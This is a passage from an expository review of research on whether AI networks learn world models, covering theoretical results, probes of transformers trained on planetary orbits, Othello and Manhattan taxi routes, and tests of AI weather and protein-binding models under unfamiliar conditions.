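Suppose the agent loses 3 percent. It makes the wrong bet only 4 percent of the time if the probabilities are 80 and 20 percent, but could make it more than three quarters of the time if they are 51 and 49 percent. Good performance therefore requires an agent to distinguish cases with clearly different prospects, but is little evidence of how it handles close calls. Apart from this limitation, Nayebi's theorems apply more widely than the earlier ones, because they require only good average performance and allow the agent to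 act at random.

The formula of Richens and colleagues also guarantees little about rare events. Suppose a transition has a true probability of one in a thousand, and an agent achieves 90 percent of the best possible success rate on goals of 101 steps. The formula then allows an error of nearly 0.005 in the estimated probability, about five times the true value. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent need not learn such transitions.

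This slack matters because real systems are imperfect. The theorems do not rule out a network that predicts very well with a model that is wrong in places, and researchers have looked for such faults in networks trained on a line like the walker's and on Othello. But the theorems also do not show that imperfect systems usually have faulty models, since a system with a perfect model can still score imperfectly if it occasionally makes mistakes in using it.

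### Rivals that no prediction can separate

Philosophers call a theory *underdetermined by data* when the evidence for it fits a rival theory equally well. Often the two theories make different predictions about something nobody has observed yet, so further tests can decide between them. The choice is harder when they make the same predictions about every possible observation.

Suppose the walker's line has two identical floors, and "stay" moves the walker to the same position on the other floor. The process has ten states, but the same sequences of moves are legal as before. A perfect predictor still needs only five states, and no amount of predictive success would favor the ten-state theory over the five-state one. Both theories are empirically adequate in van Fraassen's sense.

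Richens and colleagues give a less artificial example. Suppose an environment's state consists of two quantities, *X* and *Y*, and *X* affects *Y* within the same moment. Almost any set of transition probabilities that fits this account would also fit one in which *Y* affects *X*. An agent can pursue every goal perfectly without knowing which account is right. The agents in the 2024 theorem must know, because they have to choose well even after someone interferes with *X* or *Y* alone. Coping with new conditions therefore requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in familiar conditions.

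Nayebi proves that even exact knowledge of what every action would do does not in general answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who took a treatment and did not recover would have recovered without it. Nayebi also points out that when an agent cannot see the full state of its environment, different hidden processes can produce identical behaviour on all goals up to a given length.

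This may not be a serious objection to the model account, because if understanding the walker required knowing the number of floors, no person could understand it either. It seems more reasonable to require accuracy only about differences that some observation or intervention could reveal. A system that succeeds at a broad range of tasks must get many of those differences right, though which ones depends on the tasks. Nayebi notes that a theorem of this kind cannot show that an agent must distinguish two states if none of its goals depends on the difference.

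### A model that someone else has to extract

The conference version of the paper by Richens and colleagues had the title *General agents need world models* (2025), and a later version changed "need" to "contain". "Contain" is easy to misread, because they prove that an agent's choices determine a world model but say this does not show that the agent uses one. The term "world model" is also loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply it to learned simulators, video generators and several other things.

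A table could list the right first action for each either-or goal in the proof. Someone who consulted it could work out that "right" succeeds about 70 percent of the time from position 3, but no entry gives that figure and the table computes nothing. The proof uses only a small subset of the possible goals, so for the walker, with ten attempts at each transition, roughly 750 entries would be enough. Turing's defenders objected to Block that no such table could exist, and that objection would hold for a table covering every goal, because the number of goals grows as an exponential of an exponential in *n*. Freeborn's conditions exclude the smaller table, since only the person consulting it can derive the probabilities.

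*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot fully see their surroundings. The proof requires the agent to achieve more than half the best possible success rate, but it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can pursue the either-or goals optimally by choosing its first action well and then moving at random, since it will eventually make all the required attempts.

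This agent's first action reveals the transition probabilities, but the agent never tracks which state it is in. It therefore has at most half of a world model as defined earlier, and it may achieve a goal without detecting that it has. Cifuentes suggests that defining goals by what the agent can observe would avoid this, but an optimal agent would then not always need to model the underlying world. Penalizing the agent for taking too long might also make the theorem false. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, recover a model of what the agent will observe, assuming the environment can restart.

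Behaviour can also reveal too little, because an agent with an accurate model may plan badly. Richens and colleagues accept that a probe might then find knowledge that their method misses.

The need to remember information is a better argument for an internal model. Wentworth's post describes a regulator that receives some information, must store as little of it as possible, and only later learns which decision it faces. If the possible decisions are varied enough and the regulator always chooses optimally, its memory must be equivalent to the correct probabilities for the regulated system's state, given what it has seen, though it could store them in any code.

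*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for agents that are only nearly optimal. Suppose an agent has to reach position 5 using two buttons, one for each direction, and the buttons are secretly swapped in some episodes. Position 3 looks the same in both versions but requires a different button, so a successful agent's memory on reaching it must usually differ between the two versions. If the versions differ only in whether a button fails 10 or 20 percent of the time, the best choice is the same in both, so the agent's memory need not distinguish them.

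This shows that the memory differs, possibly by only a single bit meaning "swapped". Yamin and colleagues also prove that one can approximately decode the agent's transition probabilities from its memory, but this proof assumes that the memory is good enough to estimate the value of each action for a further set of test goals. Success at the original goals does not guarantee this.

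## What networks learned from planetary orbits and board games

The theorems do not rule out a network that predicts very well with a faulty model of its target. To find out whether training produces such networks, researchers have mainly used simulated planets and the board game Othello. They understand these targets completely, so they can compare what a network learned with the truth.

### A network trained on simulated orbits

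In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave a network a version of Kepler's problem. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets orbiting a star, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. The orbits varied in size and shape, and the stars and planets in mass. The simulation followed Newton's laws but ignored the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's.

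The network was a *transformer*, the design behind most language models. A transformer predicts the next *token* in a sequence from the earlier ones. Tokens are items from a fixed list, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. Here, the researchers made tokens by dividing each coordinate's range, 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, into 7,000 bins. The network had 109 million weights and trained on 20 billion tokens.

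The network's predictions for new solar systems had an *R*² above 0.9999. *R*² is the share of variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. One step ahead, the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had assumed the planets didn't move. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Kepler's vicarious hypothesis also passed a test on new data of the same kind. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics by looking at how it learned something new.

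### The inductive bias probe

Many patterns fit any small set of examples, so a learner that generalises from the examples has to favour some patterns over others. This tendency is its *inductive bias*. A physicist who saw a few values of an unknown quantity along an orbit would probably try formulas involving the planet's distance, speed and mass. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should have a similar bias, and their *inductive bias probe* tests whether it does. The probe trains the network a little further and examines its answers rather than its internal activity.

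The procedure is easiest to follow with the walker on a line of five positions, this time starting at position 1. The researchers begin with a network that already predicts legal moves.

1. They toss a coin for each position and label it 0 or 1.
2. They take 100 lists of moves and give each one the label of the position where it ends.
3. They train a copy of the network on these 100 examples.
4. They ask the copy to label other lists of moves.
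5. They repeat all this 100 times, with new coin tosses and a fresh copy each time.
6. They compare the labels that each copy gave to pairs of lists.

The lists "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end at position 2, so each copy should give both lists the same label. Lists that end at different positions should get different labels about half the time, because the labels are set by coin toss. One score measures how well the network *respects* the state, meaning that it gives the same label to lists that end at the same position. Another measures how well it *distinguishes* states. A network needs to do well on both, because one that always answered 1 would get a perfect first score without distinguishing any states.

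For orbits, the state consists of the two masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star. The made-up quantities were weighted sums of these numbers instead of coin tosses. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an "oracle", a simple learner that received the true state. The network did poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

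### Five laws of gravity

A more direct test used the force between a planet and its star. By Newton's law, this is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues gave the network the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system and trained it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor.

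They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To look for a formula that would describe its predictions, they used *symbolic regression*, a computer search through formulas built from a few operations, such as addition, multiplication and sines. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions each.

| Sample | Formula found for the network's forces |
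|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

None of these is Newton's law, and three of them leave out distance altogether. The oracle's predictions led to Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from one trained network, so its predictions follow a single rule, however complicated. Each sample yielded a different formula, which suggests that no short formula describes that rule well. This is still strong evidence that the network did not learn Newton's law, which is a very short formula.

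A possible objection is that the network could not have learned the forces from its data. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but that planet is also harder to move. The two effects cancel, so a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit. The positions therefore give almost no information about the planet's mass, which is needed to calculate the force.

Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. Before searching for formulas, they gave the network the true force at two moments in each test system, so only the distance was left to account for. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal both masses. This network also scored poorly, and the formula for its forces was *m*₁/*e*^*r*, which is wrong but at least gives a force that weakens with distance. The objection therefore counts against the original general test more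 than against the test of forces.

In a related test, three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of an unnamed quantity, the force, and had to supply the other values. Most results were poor. All three models could state Newton's law, so the difficulty was presumably in recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

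### Why the forces were missing

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to choices in the network's design, including the division of space into bins. The network starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so the lists for bins 3,501 and 3,502 are at first no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system. It has to learn from examples which bins are neighbours.

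Liu and colleagues examined the original network and found that it had learned this only roughly. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's activity, recovered the coordinates with an *R*² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The network's predictions were so good that it must have had more exact information about position in some form, but not in one that a weighted sum could read. In a smaller experiment with *V* bins and *D* training tokens, the error in the learned map was roughly

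1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem but creates another. When the network extends an orbit from its own predictions, small errors build up, and the predicted planet may end up in the star or fly off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, it predicted better than the binned version with every training set size they tried.

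They also changed how far back the network could look. Newton's law gives a planet's acceleration, and over a short time step

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Suppose a planet circles its star at distance 1, in units that make its acceleration there 1, and the time step is 0.2. The planet is now at (1, 0), and one step earlier it was at (0.980, −0.199). If it kept going in a straight line, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199), but it reaches (0.980, 0.199). The difference is 0.040 towards the star, which is the acceleration times 0.2². To predict the next position from only these two, a network has to compute this correction, which is the effect of the force.

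When Liu and colleagues limited the network to the last two positions, a linear probe read the force from its activity with an *R*² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the *R*² was about 0.9. But the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse could be read more accurately with 100 positions, with an *R*² of about 0.998, than with two, where it was about 0.9. They call the two-position network Newtonian because it represents forces, and the 100-position network Keplerian because it represents ellipses.

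The formula above also makes the first result less surprising. Anyone who has an accurate prediction and the two positions it was based on can recover the force by subtraction, so a network that predicts accurately from two positions is already close to representing the force. The task was also easier than the original one because every star had the same mass. A planet with a given position and velocity curves more sharply around a heavier star, so when the stars' masses differ, two positions are not enough to predict the third.

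Liu and colleagues rely on linear probes, which show that information is present but not that the network uses it. They also describe the earlier finding as showing that forces were missing from the network's internal representations, but Vafa and colleagues had tested what the network learned next. A network could fail that test even if it represented a force almost perfectly.

### The better predictor had the less exact forces

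The 100-position network predicted future positions more accurately than the two-position one. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse based on many points is less sensitive to noise than a step-by-step calculation from two points. In this experiment, someone choosing networks only by accuracy would have chosen the Keplerian one. The Newtonian one appeared only when the researchers gave the network less information.

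Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars represented a motion that Mars does not make. The orbits in Liu and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, are ellipses, and the better predictor represented their true dimensions. It therefore did more than save the appearance, though it represented what produces the motion less accurately than its rival did.

Defenders of the ability account can therefore say that the Keplerian network understands orbits better, at least if the relevant ability is predicting undisturbed ones. On the model account, which network understands better depends on which questions matter. Woodward's test includes questions about what would happen if something knocked the planet off course. The two-position network would need only the planet's new position and velocity, while the Keplerian network would have a history containing pieces of two ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that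 networks that represent forces will do better in unfamiliar conditions.

### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves records where each disc was placed but not its current colour, which can change many times.

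In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, without the board or the rules. In games it had not seen, its top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. To check that it had not memorised games, they trained another copy on data that left out every game beginning with one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02 percent.

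They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 percent of the time, but slightly more complex ones got the error down to 1.7 percent. In the intervention that Yildirim and Paul cite, the researchers adjusted the activity until the probe read one disc as the other colour, let the remaining layers run, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

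Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, can't switch the colours every turn. When they trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose from about 75 percent to as much as 99.6 percent. They could also change the network's record of who owned a disc by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activity, which worked as well as the more complicated intervention.

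Some of this accuracy might come from the list of moves alone. To measure how much, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used a predictor based on who had placed each disc, without accounting for any change of colour. It was right about 80 percent of the time. The linear black-and-white probe scored 74 percent, so its result is no evidence that the network tracks colour changes. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 99 percent against a baseline of 81 percent, a gap that the placement of discs cannot explain.

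### Rules for particular squares

A person following a game updates the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that the network can't do this, because it would need a layer for every move, and a game can have 60. It has only eight layers, so it has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves.

OthelloGPT seems to work out the state of the board partly with many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that follows one of them: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is often right, but it can be wrong if the move at A4 captured discs in another direction. It also applies only to those squares, so the network needs other neurons for the same pattern elsewhere. Researchers call a collection of such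 rules a "bag of heuristics".

Singh and colleagues tested how much of the network works this way. For each neuron they built a small flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, at most four questions deep. In the sixth of the eight layers, which helps to identify legal moves, these flowcharts accounted well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network's accuracy stayed high when such neurons were replaced with their flowcharts, but removing the neurons made it fall sharply. The other neurons probably do something less rule-like, and Singh and colleagues cite a separate mechanism that tracks changes of ownership across the whole board. The bag of heuristics therefore accurately describes part of the network.

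The network does not always need the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, it often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the whole board becomes correct. By then few squares are empty, and most of those may be legal, so a simpler method could be enough. Altering the internal board still changed the moves appropriately at this stage, so the network seems to use both methods.

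The network still represents the state of the game very well, but it works out changes of state piecemeal, much as one would expect from Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis.

A patchwork may fail in positions that rarely come up. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports a search for sequences that would lead game-playing networks into illegal moves. The search succeeded against networks from every training setup, including some that had looked faultless. The paper also reports that probes of the board "seem to be mostly independent of generation". This is hard to reconcile with the Othello interventions, although the two kinds of evidence don't strictly conflict. Changing the internal board could change the moves even if some illegal moves don't come from errors in that board.

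### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied their inductive bias probe to transformers trained on Othello and on the line. On the original task, the transformers' top choices were legal 99.9 percent of the time in Othello and always on the line, but they did much less well on the probe. The table compares them with transformers that learned the made-up labels without any earlier training.

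| Transformer | Respects the state | Distinguishes states |
|---|---|---|
| Line, no earlier training | 0.268 | 0.742 |
| Line, trained on moves | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Othello, no earlier training | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Othello, trained on moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

A perfect model would score 1 and an uninformative one 0. An appendix to the paper reverses these values but says that larger values are better. If the scale is linear, 0.703 means that two lists of moves leading to the same Othello board got the same label about 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A score of 0.624 would then mean that different boards got different labels about 31 percent of the time, compared with an ideal of 50 percent. Learning to play legal Othello moves left the first score almost unchanged and lowered the second.

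An older type of network called an LSTM did much better on the line, with scores of 0.782 and 0.921. Unlike a transformer, an LSTM carries forward only a running summary of the moves, so it has to track all five positions just to predict which moves are legal.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states by their legal next moves, so they split the second score in two. The transformer scored 0.625 for different Othello boards with different legal moves and 0.458 for different boards with the same legal moves. On the line, the figures were 0.710 and 0.626. When they trained networks to output the whole board, the networks often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the correct one.

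Part of the gap may arise simply because the network treats similar states alike. Boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common than other boards do, just as positions 2, 3 and 4 are next to one another.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) independently support the grouping in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They trained a new Othello network and traced which parts of the training signal had shaped its representation of each square. Some of the signal came directly from predicting the next move for squares that affect the next legal moves, but this direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero for the other squares.

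The network learned those other squares anyway, though less well. One reason is that information about a square may help with a later move, so training rewards the network for computing it in advance. Another is that the network uses the same weights throughout the game, so it also computes for every other move what it learns to compute for one. The difference between the two kinds of square was largest in the layers closest to the output.

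### Readable, but no guide to new learning

A network can contain a nearly perfect representation of the board and still not rely on it when learning something new. This is partly because the two tests supply very different amounts of information. The linear probes of Nanda and colleagues needed around 100,000 training samples, each labeled with the correct state of every square. In the inductive bias probe, a network gets 100 examples, each labeled with a single 0 or 1. The network's activity contains the board but also other information, such as the legal moves, and the network can use any of this to fit the examples.

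Training tends to favour the features that are largest in a network's activity. For example, a single layer might start with zero weights and add up two features, one for the board with size 1 and one for the legal moves with size 10. If both fit the 100 training examples equally well, training changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so the weight on the legal moves grows ten times as fast. That weight is then multiplied by a feature ten times as large, so the legal moves contribute 100 times as much to the answer, or about 99 percent of it. When the two features disagree in a new case, the layer's answer follows the legal moves.

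A probe for the board would still succeed, because it has enough labelled samples to learn a large weight for the small feature. This is only an illustration, since further training of a real network changes many layers at once, but it shows that the findings are compatible. Training on Othello connected the network's representation of the board to its predicted moves, which is why intervening on that representation changes the moves. A made-up label has no such connection until the 100 examples create one, and they may instead connect the label to something else.

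### Doubts about the probe

Labels assigned to each board by coin toss are an odd thing to learn. If a network stores the board as 64 separate squares, its representations of two boards that differ by one disc will be almost identical, and it will tend to give them the same label. That is sensible for most real questions, such as who has more discs, but it lowers the network's score for distinguishing states. It does not explain the other weakness, which is that the network sometimes gives the same board different labels depending on the order of the moves.

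Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks to answer questions about the board, and the earlier training helped. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75.4 to 95.6 percent on which colour had more discs, and from 85.5 to 96.5 percent on whether black had more discs in the top or the bottom half. The network had evidently learned something about the board that transferred to new tasks, although its scores on the inductive bias probe had not improved.

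Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better scores on the probe also did better on these questions. They combine the two scores into one number and report its correlation with performance, but leave out the plus or minus signs. The correlations with accuracy, calculated from their published results for all ten networks, are about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for the three questions, which means the networks with higher scores did worse. One network with an extreme score accounts for much of this, but the correlations are still negative without it. These results do not support using the probe to predict how well a network will learn real tasks.

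The scores also depend on the set-up. With 500 examples instead of 100, the Othello transformer's score for respecting the state falls from 0.703 to 0.578, and its score for distinguishing states rises from 0.624 to 0.853. But the probe has an advantage over reading the network's internal activity, because it doesn't depend on whether the network stores discs as black and white or as mine and yours.

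The force test is better evidence than these scores because it uses a real physical quantity and the oracle shows that the task was feasible. It shows that one very accurate network did not learn Newton's law in a form it could readily apply. It does not show that transformers in general cannot represent forces, since changes to the design made forces much easier to read.

### General relativity from the physics of 1911

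Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much harder version of the step from Kepler to Newton. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), his test is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

A network trained to predict orbits would gain almost no accuracy by learning general relativity. The best-known error in Newtonian predictions before that theory was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts 43 arcseconds a century more than Newtonian physics predicts. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, this is about 12,000 kilometres a century. The bins in Vafa and colleagues' simulation were about 2.1 million kilometres wide, so the error would take more than 17,000 years to add up to one bin.

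Einstein relied instead on the principle that someone falling freely does not feel gravity. In 1911 he used it to predict that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the value that general relativity gives. A system could therefore reproduce his 1911 reasoning and predict a real effect without having the finished theory.

The test measures whether a system can find a theory, which Wu separates from being able to use one, so even a complete success would not show that the system could apply general relativity well. The test would also be hard to run fairly. The training text would have to exclude later editions and commentaries that mention the answer, and the designers' own knowledge of the answer can influence the design. Liu and colleagues, for example, chose a history of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more.

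## What happens when conditions change

Defenders of the ability account and of the model account can both test a system by changing the conditions and seeing whether it still works. For the model account, a failure is evidence that the internal model is missing or wrong. The strength of that evidence varies a good deal. In the best-studied case, researchers blamed a network's failures on an incoherent map, and two years later another team found an accurate map inside the network.

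### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. They built the training examples from the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example named a start and a destination, then listed the turns, such as "north, north-west, east". The transformers never received the map itself. One was trained on the shortest routes and another on random walks, which wander before reaching the destination.

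Nearly all the networks' routes between new pairs of points were valid, and 97 percent of those from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible. The turn that a network ranked first at each step was almost always legal.

A model's ability to produce legal turns is weak evidence that it has a map, as Vafa and colleagues show with a simple game. Two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board will choose a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

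They therefore looked at longer stretches of route. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. The random-walk network got this right only about half the time, and the shortest-route network about a tenth of the time. They also drew the map that each network's routes implied, adding a false street only when they could not fit a route to the real ones. Even the random-walk network's map had streets that supposedly led north-west but ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers.

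The practical test was to force detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, a random legal turn replaced the one the network chose, and the network continued from there. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a forced turn at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 99 |
| 1% | 69 | 99 |
| 10% | 8 | 100 |
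| 50% | 0 | 97 |
| 75% | 0 | 74 |

The 1 percent row suggests that a single forced turn was usually enough to ruin a route from the shortest-route network. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so the chance of a route with no forced turn was roughly 0.99³⁸, or 68 percent, and almost exactly that share of its routes was valid. Yet a forced turn only moves the taxi to another intersection, and someone with a street map could find the shortest route from there.

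### The map was there

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) read the taxi's position from the random-walk network's internal activity. For each intersection, they averaged this activity across rides when the taxi was there, then used the averages to identify the taxi's position on new rides. They identified the position correctly at least nine times in ten for 99.6 percent of intersections.

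The researchers then tested whether the network used this information by editing its activity. They chose two intersections, each one move from the same destination but in different directions. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted that intersection's pattern from the network's activity and added the pattern for the second. In 93 percent of 200 trials, the network output the move that would have been right from the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8 percent of trials when they added a random intersection's pattern.

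The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pattern that records the direction of the destination. When they disabled it, the network still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

The network had a good map but still sent taxis down streets that don't exist because its patterns for different intersections overlap. It packs the patterns for more than 4,500 intersections into a space with far fewer dimensions. Normally the pattern for the taxi's true position is by far the strongest, but it weakens when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination. The pattern for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network makes a move that is legal there but may be impossible at the taxi's true position. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 from the goal made up 0.1 percent of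 the training data, but 5.4 percent of the test that had produced the impossible map.

When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the network's pattern for the true position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and success on a severe detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. More than a quarter of the detours still failed, but the improvement supports their diagnosis that the network had a good street map and lost track of its position on it.

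Vafa and colleagues had anticipated an objection of this kind. They took correct routes, changed turns at random until the error rate matched the network's, and reconstructed the map that these altered routes implied. This map was much closer to the real one than the network's was, so they concluded that the network was not just making occasional mistakes with a correct map. But a lost visitor's mistakes are not random, because each wrong turn would be right at some other corner. Such mistakes could well distort an implied map more than random ones do.

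The later work also changes the interpretation of the finding that networks, such as the Othello network, group together states with the same legal moves. The taxi network gives similar patterns to intersections with the same exits. If it confuses two of them, its next move will still be legal, and it can use its record of recent positions to correct the mistake before it matters. The grouping is therefore somewhat useful, and the network has a detailed map as well.

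Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7 percent of intersections from the shortest-route network's activity, and the network never completed the severe detour test. An earlier probe by Vafa and colleagues had located the taxi in 91 percent of examples in the same network, but that figure is a share of examples, not of intersections that can be read reliably. Inferring a missing map from failed detours seems to have been right for this network, although it was wrong for the random-walk network. The impossible streets did not distinguish the two cases.

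### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Conventional weather models solve equations for the motion of the air, and these equations apply to record-breaking storms as well as ordinary ones. AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, so an unprecedented storm tests whether they have learned something equally general.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created such a test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing storms from a model's training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data. The researchers trained copies of a model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One copy was trained on all the data, and another on data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above (sustained winds of at least 178 kilometres an hour). For other copies,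 they removed these strong storms only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They then tested the copies on Category 5 storms (at least 252 kilometres an hour) from 2018 to 2023.

The copy trained without strong storms could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. A general accuracy score would not have revealed this, because all the copies forecast ordinary global weather about equally well. But Sun and colleagues report that the model showed promise in forecasting strong storms in one region after learning from them in another. A purely local pattern would not carry over from the Pacific to the Atlantic, so the network had probably learned something about strong storms in general, though apparently not how a weak storm becomes strong. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* uses the term "translocation" for this kind of transfer and applies it to Dubai's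 unprecedented rainfall in 2024.

A broader study by Zhang and colleagues seemed to confirm the failure. It compared three AI models with a leading physics-based one on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and the shortfall grew with the size of the record. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that such models are structurally unable to extrapolate. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reply that even a perfect forecast would show the same pattern if it gave only a single number.

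Suppose that on certain days, the best possible information a week ahead gives a bell-shaped spread of temperatures with an average of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The record is 40 °C. A model trained to minimise its squared error will forecast 38 °C every time, and no other single number would do better. About 16 percent of these days will break the record. Their average temperature is 41.1 °C, so the forecast is about 3 degrees too low on those days. On days above 42 °C, the average is 42.7 °C and the forecast is 4.7 degrees too low. The shortfall grows with the size of the record because the researcher selects the days by how hot they turned out to be, so it would occur even if the model extrapolated perfectly.

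A fairer test is whether a model gives a record-breaking event a reasonable probability beforehand. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes, comparing the weather over land in 2022 with the records of 1979 to 2021. Their score penalises both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI systems' penalties were 18 to 34 percent lower than those of the leading physics-based system for heat records, and 34 to 41 percent lower for cold. Ten days ahead, they were only 2 to 10 percent lower for heat and 9 to 17 percent lower for cold. Results for wind were mixed, and one small AI system did worse than the physics-based one throughout.

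In forecasts made two days ahead, the AI systems' lead grew to more than 55 percent for heat far beyond the old records. But there were only 28 such cases, counting each place and time separately. The physics-based system had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it happened, and most of the lead came from avoiding false alarms. Some of the advantage at the record level also disappears when the forecasts are checked against a different reconstruction of the weather.

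Results from other recent tests are mostly similar. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that the AI models missed far fewer heat records than the physics-based forecasts. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 tropical cyclones and finds that the operational AI models gained more on the physics-based system near cyclones than globally. These models also reproduced how wind and pressure vary together in a physics-based analysis. That relationship is part of how a storm works, and a forecast could score well on wind and pressure separately without getting it right.

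None of this shows that AI models can extrapolate in the sense Sun and colleagues tested. Record weather for Norway in May could be ordinary somewhere else, so a global training set probably includes similar weather. The storms deleted from the training data had no counterpart in what remained. The two findings are consistent if these models transfer well between places but poorly from weak events to strong ones. However, the storm test used one older model, and repeating it with newer systems would be more informative.

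### Proteins with altered binding sites

Programs such as AlphaFold 3 predict how a protein and a smaller molecule, called a ligand, fit together. Drug designers care about this because most drugs are ligands. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs by changing the protein so that the ligand should no longer fit the same way.

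In one test of programs that predict how proteins bind other molecules, researchers altered CDK2, an enzyme that holds the molecule ATP in a pocket. They replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In a second version they used phenylalanine, whose bulky ring takes up much of the room. The programs still tended to predict that ATP would bind in the original pocket, as if the contacts or the space were still there.

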